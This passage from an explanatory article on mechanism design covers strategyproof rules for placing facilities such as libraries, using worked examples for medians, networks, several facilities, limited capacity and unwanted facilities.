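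With three projects, the possible divisions no longer lie on a line, and the rescaling means that honest voting is not always best. In two of the four sets of ideals in the experiment, one of the five participants could have gained by voting dishonestly. In one of these sets, that participant's ideal was 20, 20 and 60, and honest votes by all five would have led to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30 instead, the participant could have obtained exactly their ideal. Nobody in this position found the opportunity. In the other two sets, honest voting by everyone was an equilibrium.

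| | Average | Rescaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Outcome the same as under honest voting | 0% | 13.5% |
| Efficient outcomes, ideals of others unknown | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Efficient outcomes, ideals of others known | 64.8% | 88.9% |
| Mean payoff per round, in points | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Four in five votes under the median were therefore false. Applying the payoff formula to the four sets of ideals shows that honest voting under the rescaled median would have earned participants about 48 points per round, 9 more than they got.

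However, many of the false votes were harmless. About 60 per cent of all votes under the median were best replies to honest voting by the rest of the group. For example, if the resident at 10 reports 0 and the residents at 60 and 90 both report 100, the library still goes to 30. Exaggeration moves the library only when the resident in the middle also exaggerates, or when someone misjudges which side of the middle they are on. Both mistakes are less likely when people know one another's ideals, and the share of groups that reached the honest outcome rose from 7 per cent to 24 per cent when participants had this information.

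In each group of five, Puppe and Rollmann call one participant pivotal. In two of the four sets of ideals this was the person whose ideal was the median for every project, and in the other two it was the person who could have gained by a false vote. With full information, pivotal participants voted honestly 42 per cent of the time and the others 19 per cent, so people had some sense of when their vote mattered.

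Participants became less honest with practice under both the average and the median. Theory predicts this for the average, where honest votes among participants without information about the others fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth, as people learned to propose extreme splits. Under the median, participants learned nothing from lies that left the outcome unchanged, and some wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others.

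Puppe and Rollmann find the same habit in an earlier experiment on a line, from Block's 2014 doctoral thesis. People whose vote would not change the result often voted falsely, though an honest vote would have served them equally well. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that the inefficient equilibria that worried Saijo and colleagues seem to play no role in practice. Their own results support this for groups with full information, where nearly nine in ten outcomes were efficient. Without full information, three in ten were inefficient, which looks more like scattered error than agreement on a bad point. Their experiment did not test groups with a shared wrong expectation, such as a rumour that the council has already chosen 95, and such groups might behave differently.

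### Obvious strategyproofness

A resident has to compare outcomes for every possible set of neighbours' reports to see that honesty is best under the median. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategyproofness, a test for rules that spare people this reasoning.

The council runs the rule as a series of questions to one resident at a time. At each question, the resident compares the worst outcome that could follow an honest answer with the best outcome that could follow any other answer. If the worst honest outcome is always at least as good, honesty is obviously best for that resident. A rule is obviously strategyproof if some series of questions produces its outcomes and makes honesty obviously best for everyone.

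The median of three reports is not obviously strategyproof. In any series of questions that always ends at the median, somebody must be the first to face a real choice. Suppose this resident lives at 40. The other two can still put the library anywhere, whatever the resident answers, because two matching reports out of three determine the median. So an honest answer might lead to 100 and a false one to 40. To see that lying cannot help, the resident has to notice that neighbours who would send the library to 100 after an honest answer would also do so after a false one. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), by Bade and Gonczarowski, makes the same argument for any median of three or more voters.

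Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2019), in *On Obvious Strategy-proofness and Single-peakedness*, identify exactly which generalised medians pass when the list of sites is finite. Their test uses the winning coalitions, the groups that can keep the library at a site or further left. Call a winning coalition minimal if it would stop winning without any one of its members. At every site except the last, two conditions must hold:

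- For each *k* up to the size of the largest minimal coalition, at least *k* − 1 people belong to all the minimal coalitions with *k* or more members.
- If some minimal coalition has two or more members, then somebody who belongs to all coalitions of that kind must form a minimal coalition at the next site, together with the people who belong to every minimal coalition there.

The second condition protects a person who lets the library pass one site, because they can then stop it at the next.

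For the median of three residents, the minimal coalitions at each site are the three pairs. With *k* = 2, at least one resident would have to belong to all three pairs, and none does. An anonymous rule fails in the same way whenever a site needs the support of more than one resident but fewer than all of them. It therefore passes only if, at each site, either any single resident can stop the library or all of them are needed to stop it.

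A coalition that wins at one site also wins at every site further right, so there is some site *x*\* where the requirement switches from everyone to anyone. This gives the rule with all *n* − 1 phantoms at *x*\*, which builds at *x*\* unless all the reports lie on the same side of it. Building at the lowest or the highest report are the special cases with *x*\* at one end of the street. Neither the ordinary median nor the rule with evenly spread phantoms has this form.

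Suppose the default is 50 and the sites are ten apart. The council asks one resident whether to stay at 50, go west or go east. If the answer is east, it asks everyone in turn whether the library may move to 60, then to 70, and so on, stopping as soon as anyone refuses. A resident at 80 risks nothing by agreeing to leave 50. At worst a neighbour refuses and the library stays at 50, and the resident could do no better than 50 by refusing. Once the library gets to 80, the resident can stop it there.

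The format matters as well as the rule. If residents handed in sealed reports under the same rule, the resident at 80 would no longer find honesty obvious, since an honest report could put the facility at 50 and a report of 70 could put it at 70. Auction experiments offer some evidence that people respond to this kind of difference. Arribillaga and colleagues cite 1987 experiments by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, in which people behaved differently in a sealed second-price auction and in one where the price rises until a single bidder remains, although the two are equivalent in theory.

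Asking residents in turn doesn't make the rule secure. If everyone lives at 90 and each resident plans to refuse any move from 50, no one can change the result alone. But the last resident asked would have to plan to refuse a move even if everyone else had accepted it, which is harder to imagine than five careless sealed reports.

Rules that treat people differently have a little more room. In the earlier example with three residents, resident 1 decided alone between 40 and 60 and needed the agreement of one of the other two to go outside that range. This rule fails if the street has sites at 0 and 10. Resident 1 is the only person who belongs to every minimal coalition at 0, so the second condition requires resident 1 to win alone at 10, which they cannot do. The rule passes if going below 40 or above 60 requires the consent of all three. Bade and Gonczarowski call rules of this kind dictatorships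 with safeguards against extremism, and find that on an infinite row of sites every unanimous rule that passes is a combination of the lowest report, the highest report and dictatorship.

How much the council loses by using an obviously strategyproof rule depends on what it wants to minimise. For the five homes, a default at 50 gives a total distance of 140, against 120 for the median. In the worst case, one resident lives at the default and the other four all live at another point. The library then stays at the default, and the total is four times the lowest possible. If the council wants to minimise the longest walk, it loses nothing in the worst case, because under every efficient strategyproof rule the longest walk can be up to twice the lowest possible.

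## Two dimensions, loops, several facilities and unwanted facilities

So far the council has had to place one library on one street. The library has room for everybody, and everybody wants it nearby. Moulin's theorem still holds under some changes to this problem, but others bring dictatorship back.

### Two dimensions

A site on a map has two coordinates, east and north, and the council can take the median of the residents' positions in each direction. If three residents live at (0, 0), (40, 0) and (0, 40), both medians are 0 and the library goes to (0, 0).

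This rule is strategyproof if preferences are separable, meaning that each resident has a single-peaked ranking of east–west positions that doesn't depend on the north–south position, and vice versa. A false report is then a separate lie about each coordinate, and neither lie can help. Preferences based on straight-line distance are separable. Border and Jordan prove that, with separable preferences, every strategyproof onto rule works one coordinate at a time. The two coordinates can have different rules, so the council could use the median for east–west and let one resident decide north–south.

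Group strategyproofness does not carry over to two dimensions. The residents at (40, 0) and (0, 40) can both report (20, 20), which moves the library there and cuts each of their walks from 40 to about 28. With three coordinates, the medians may not even be efficient. Suppose three committee members must agree on three numbers, and their peaks are (30, 0, 0), (0, 30, 0) and (0, 0, 30). The medians give (0, 0, 0), which is 30 from each member's peak, while (10, 10, 10) is only about 24.5 from each.

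On a map, the medians minimise the total distance for people who can walk only along a grid of streets. A grid walk is at least as long as the straight line and at most √2 times as long, so the total straight-line distance is at most √2 (about 1.41) times the lowest possible. The axes can point in any direction, because straight-line distance is separable whichever way they point. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, draws the direction at random before taking the medians, and so does better than is possible without a lottery.

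If residents care only about straight-line distance, some strategyproof rules cannot be split into a separate rule for each coordinate, whatever the axes. In Border and Jordan's example, the first of two residents lives at the tip of a wedge on the map, and the library goes to the point of the wedge nearest the second resident's home. The second resident cannot gain by lying. The first cannot either, because there is a wider wedge with its tip at the second resident's home, and the same site is the point of that wedge nearest the first resident's home.

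Strategyproofness is harder to achieve when preferences are not separable. Ann lives at (50, 50), next to a diagonal tram line, and would like the library 1 unit further west for every 2 units it moves north. Bob lives at (20, 80) and cares about straight-line distance. Suppose Ann decides the east–west position and Bob the north–south one. If Bob reports 80, Ann can get any point at that latitude by reporting separable preferences. A strategyproof rule must therefore give her the best of them, (35, 80), 15 units from Bob's home. If Bob reports 86 instead, Ann's best point is (32, 86), about 13.4 units from Bob's home, so Bob gains by lying.

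Border and Jordan prove that every strategyproof onto rule is dictatorial if residents may have quadratic preferences that link the coordinates in this way, even slightly. The council could avoid this if everyone had the same link and the council knew it, because it could then redraw the map with axes along which everyone's preferences are separable. Border and Jordan leave open whether dictatorship returns because the links differ between people or because the council doesn't know them in advance.

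### Trees and loops

The median is also strategyproof on a tree, which is a road network without loops. Suppose three roads meet at a junction. Two residents live on the first road, 10 and 40 from the junction, two on the second, at 20 and 30, and one on the third, at 15. To find the median, the council can start anywhere and keep moving the library towards more than half the residents until no direction has a majority. Here it stops at the junction, because no road has more than two of the five residents. Each resident already counts towards moving the library onto their own road, so a false report cannot bring it closer.

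Schummer and Vohra (2002), in *Strategy-Proof Location on a Network*, describe all the strategyproof onto rules on a tree when residents care only about distance. Each rule consists of a generalised median for every path between two road ends, and these medians must be consistent with one another. For each path, the council treats every resident as living at the nearest point on it. Along the path from the first road to the second, the homes are then at −40, −10, 0, 20 and 30, where 0 is the junction, and the median is 0. The library goes to the point that is the generalised median of every path through it.

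Filimonov and Meir give an equivalent condition in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees*. Under this condition, when one resident changes their report, the library either stays where it is or moves along part of the route from the old report to the new one, in that direction.

Schummer and Vohra found that every strategyproof onto rule on a ring road is a dictatorship. On a street, nobody would rank the middle of three sites last, but a ring road has no middle. Suppose the ring is 100 long and the possible sites are at 0, 30 and 65. A resident at 5 ranks them 0, 30, 65, and a resident at 95 ranks them 0, 65, 30. Residents at 25, 35, 60 and 70 have the other four rankings. Since all six rankings are possible, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly if the council can build only at these three sites.

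On a street, the median also has the lowest total distance to the homes, so the council might try building at the home with the lowest total on the ring. If the homes are at 0, 40 and 55, the totals are 85, 55 and 60, and the library goes to 40. The resident at 55 can report 61, which changes the totals to 79, 61 and 60 and moves the library to 61, only 6 from their real home instead of 15. The false report is farther from the home at 40 but closer to the home at 0 the other way round the ring, whereas on a street it would be farther from both.

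Most real networks have both loops and side roads. Schummer and Vohra show that a strategyproof onto rule for such a network need not be dictatorial, but that any loop gives one resident substantial power to decide the location. Dictatorship can make the total distance much larger than the minimum, with an approximation ratio of *n* − 1 according to *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (2026).

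Lotteries do much better. Building at the home of a randomly drawn resident has a ratio of at most 2 − 2/*n* on any network. On a ring road with an odd number of residents, the council can improve on this by choosing each home with probability proportional to the length of the arc opposite it. In the example with three homes, the opposite arc has length 40 for the home at 55, 45 for the home at 40 and 15 for the home at 0, so the probabilities are 40, 45 and 15 per cent.

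With three residents, the probability that the lottery picks a resident's home depends only on where the other two live, so nobody can change their own probability. The resident at 55 has an expected walk of 13.5 if they report honestly and 17.7 if they report 61. Farjoun (2025), in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD*, credits Meir (2019) with proving that this lottery is strategyproof in expectation for every odd number of residents.

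The lottery's ratio is 5/4 for three residents, and Farjoun proves that it is 7 − 4√2, or about 1.34, for five. The ratio approaches 2 as the population grows. *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2025) combines the lottery with the random draw of a resident, which gives a ratio of at most 7/4 for any odd number of residents. The best possible ratio is unknown even for three residents, where it is between about 1.05 and 7/6.

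If the council wants to shorten the longest walk, a strategyproof lottery can guarantee a better result on a ring road than on trees. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) gives a group strategyproof lottery with a ratio of 3/2 on a ring and proves that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio much below 2 on trees.

### Several libraries

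If the council builds several libraries, each resident cares only about the nearest one, so preferences over the outcomes are no longer single-peaked. Suppose two libraries on the street are 40 apart. A resident at 60 walks 0 if the libraries are at 20 and 60, 20 if they are at 40 and 80, and 0 again if they are at 60 and 100.

Minimising total distance is no longer strategyproof when there are two facilities. Suppose three residents live at 25, 60 and 90, and the council builds two libraries, choosing the lower site if there is a tie. The libraries go to 25 and 60, and the resident at 90 walks 30. If this resident reports 100 instead, the total reported distance is smallest when the residents at 25 and 60 share a library. The libraries then go to 25 and 100, and the resident at 90 walks 10.

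Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, worked out which rules remain without lotteries. They require a bounded approximation ratio, meaning one with a limit that depends only on the numbers of people and libraries. This excludes some strategyproof rules, such as building at the second-lowest and fourth-lowest of five reports. If one resident lives at 0 and the other four at 100, that rule puts both libraries at 100, although putting one at 0 and the other at 100 would mean nobody had to walk.

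Fotakis and Tzamos prove that with two libraries and at least five residents, the council must either build at the lowest and highest reports or always build one library at the same person's home. Only the first rule treats everyone alike. Its ratio is *n* − 2, the best possible without a lottery. For example, if the homes are at 0, 10, 10, 10 and 100, three people walk 10 under this rule, but only one would if the libraries were at 10 and 100.

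A rule that puts one library at a dictator's home still has to place the second. Suppose the dictator lives at 60 on a line without ends, and the outermost homes are at 10 and 90. The council could put the second library at the outermost home on the longer side, which is 10. But the resident at 90 could then report 115, which would make the upper side longer and put a library 25 away from them instead of 30. The rule that Fotakis and Tzamos describe also uses the longer side, but it puts the second library at least twice as far from the dictator as the outermost home on the shorter side. The second library is then at 0 if the resident at 90 reports honestly and at 160 if they report 115. Both are farther from them than the library at 60, so they gain nothing by lying.

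The proof reduces the problem to Moulin's. If two residents live close together and a third lives far away, the council must build one library for the distant resident and one between the two neighbours to keep the ratio bounded. The neighbours then face a problem with a single library, which must go to the median of their homes and a phantom. Fotakis and Tzamos show that the phantom must be at one of two extremes, whoever the distant resident is and wherever they live. One extreme leads to a dictator and the other to libraries at the outermost homes.

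With three or more libraries, no deterministic strategyproof rule can treat everyone alike and have a bounded ratio, even if there is only one more resident than there are libraries. On a star-shaped network, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio even with two libraries and three residents, whether or not it treats everyone alike.

Lotteries help here too. In 2010 Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu proposed building the first library at a random resident's home and the second at another resident's home, chosen with probability proportional to its distance from the first. This rule is strategyproof in expectation and has a ratio of at most 4. Ma and Peng improved on that ratio in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2026) by sometimes drawing both homes together, with probability proportional to the distance between them.

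*Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) extends the idea to three libraries. The first again goes to a random resident's home. The council then gives each pair of other homes a weight, the product of the two gaps there would be between neighbouring libraries, and chooses a pair with probability proportional to its weight. In the usual example, if the first library goes to 10, the pair 60 and 90 has weight 50 × 30 = 1,500 and the pair 20 and 30 has weight 10 × 10 = 100. All six pairs together have weight 4,500, so the council builds at 60 and 90 with probability 1/3 and at 20 and 30 with probability 1/45. The rule is strategyproof in expectation, and its ratio is at most 8 however many residents there are. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the rule and proved the results.

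The same method fails with four or more libraries. Two reports of the same address have no gap between them, so the lottery never selects both. If a resident has many neighbours at the same address and reports a point very slightly to one side, the lottery can select the false report together with a neighbour's honest one. These combinations leave the resident with no walk and make combinations with a long walk less likely. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki give an example in which this benefit outweighs the small disadvantage of lying.

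*Strategyproof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2013) gives a lottery for any number of libraries. The council covers all the homes with equal intervals, one per library, that are as short as possible. A coin toss decides which end of each interval gets the library, with neighbouring intervals using opposite ends. With two libraries and the usual five homes, the intervals could be 10 to 40 and 60 to 90. The libraries then go to 10 and 90 or to 40 and 60, and everyone has an expected walk of 15. If the resident at 90 reports 100, the length of each interval grows from 30 to 40 and this resident's expected walk rises to 20. The lottery is group strategyproof, and its ratio for the longest walk is at most 2. Versions of it work for costs that rise more and more slowly with distance, but not for costs that rise faster and faster.

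| Libraries on a line | Best ratio for total distance without a lottery | Ratio for total distance with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | *n* − 2 | below 4 |
| 3 | no limit if the rule treats everyone alike | at most 8 |
| 4 or more | no limit if the rule treats everyone alike | at most *n* |

### Limited room

Suppose one library has fewer places than there are residents and admits those who live nearest. Whether a resident gets a place then depends on where the neighbours live as well. Aziz, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *The Capacity Constrained Facility Location problem*, point out that moving the library towards a resident never makes that resident lose their place, because the move brings no neighbour closer by more than it brings the resident. Preferences therefore stay single-peaked in a weak sense, and the min–max rules are still strategyproof.

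The rules with symmetric jumps are not strategyproof when the library has limited places. Suppose the council builds at 25 or 75, whichever is nearer to one particular resident's report. That resident lives at 37.5 and everyone else lives at 25. If the resident reports honestly, the library goes to 25 and the others take all the places. If the resident reports 60, the library goes to 75, and the resident is now the closest and gets in.

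When people crowd at one end of a gap, a person at the gap's midpoint is no longer indifferent between the two ends. Aziz, Chan and colleagues prove that whenever there are fewer places than residents, the strategyproof rules are exactly the min–max rules, without assuming that a rule is onto, continuous or unanimous.

They measure welfare by giving each resident who gets in 100 minus their distance, and everyone else 0. Choosing the site with the highest welfare is open to manipulation unless the library has room for only one person or for everyone. With *c* places, where *c* is no more than about half the number of residents, no strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2*c*/(*c* + 1), and the median achieves this ratio. Suppose there are two places, and two residents live at 0, one at 50 and two at 100. The median admits the resident at 50 and one other, giving a welfare of 150, whereas a library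 at 0 would give 200.

If the council instead issues permits to decide who may use the library, no anonymous rule that chooses both the site and the users is strategyproof.

Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits*, shows that when two libraries of equal size have exactly enough room for everybody, the only anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rule builds them at the two middle reports. If the libraries differ in size or have places to spare, no such rule exists.

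### Sites of different quality

Some sites may be harder to reach than others, for example because they are on a steep hill. Suppose a resident's cost is their distance to the library multiplied by a factor that depends on the library's site. Everyone still likes their own home best, because the cost there is zero, but preferences may no longer be single-peaked, and residents can then manipulate the median. Suppose the factor is 2 at 30 and 1 at 20. The median of the usual five homes is 30, so the resident at 60 has a cost of 30 × 2 = 60. By reporting 15, this resident moves the median to 20 and lowers the cost to 40 × 1 = 40.

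The median remains safe if the factor changes slowly enough along the street. Write *q*(*y*) for the factor at *y*. The costs of residents at 0 and 100 are then

*y* × *q*(*y*) and (100 − *y*) × *q*(*y*).

If the first expression rises and the second falls as *y* increases, everyone's preferences are single-peaked. For a resident who lives between the two ends, the cost above their home is a multiple of the first expression minus a multiple of the second, so it rises with *y*. Below their home the signs are reversed, so it falls. A factor that grows steadily from 1 at 0 to 2 at 100 meets this condition. The example with the hill does not, because the second expression rises from 80 at 20 to 140 at 30.

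### Unwanted facilities

People who want a prison or a waste plant as far away as possible have single-dipped preferences, with one worst point instead of one peak. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues credit Barberà and co-authors (2012) and Manjunath (2014) with proving that, under such preferences, every strategyproof rule has at most two possible outcomes.

An example with two people and three sites, *x*, *y* and *z* from west to east, shows why. Nobody with single-dipped preferences ranks the middle site first. Suppose a strategyproof rule can select each of the three sites, and selects *y* when Ann's ranking is *xyz* and Bob's is *zyx*.

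Now suppose Ann's ranking is *xzy* instead. The outcome cannot be *x*, or Ann would have gained by reporting *xzy* when her true ranking was *xyz*. It cannot be *y*, her last choice, because she could then gain by reporting *zyx*. Both people would rank *z* first, and the rule would have to select *z*. So the outcome is *z*. By the mirror-image argument, if Ann has *xyz* and Bob has *zxy*, the outcome is *x*.

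Finally, suppose Ann ranks the options *xzy* and Bob ranks them *zxy*. Bob could get *z*, his favourite, by reporting *zyx*, so a strategyproof rule must choose *z*. Ann could get *x*, her favourite, by reporting *xyz*, so the rule must also choose *x*. It cannot choose both, so no strategyproof rule can make the original compromise.

The council can still let residents vote between two sites. If the two sites are the ends of the street, a majority vote is efficient, because everybody's favourite site is one of the ends. But the residents' total distance from the prison may be far below the maximum. If three residents live at 49 and two at 100, the majority sends the prison to 100. The total is then 153, compared with 347 if the prison were at 0.

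Dog owners may have single-peaked preferences over the location of a dog park, while some of their neighbours have single-dipped ones. This mixture brings dictatorship back if anyone may have either type. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues characterise the strategyproof rules when the council knows each person's type. The dog owners report first, and their peaks narrow the choice to one site or two adjacent sites. If two remain, the council also considers the other residents' reports when choosing between them. For example, with possible plots at 5, 45 and 80, the owners' reports might leave 5 and 45, and the other residents could then vote.

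If the rule can build anywhere on the street, no two sites are neighbours in this sense, so the owners' reports alone always decide the outcome. The council can give the other residents a say only by leaving gaps between the possible sites. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that if the rule must also be efficient and the park could in principle go anywhere, the council can do this only by limiting the choice to the two ends of the street.
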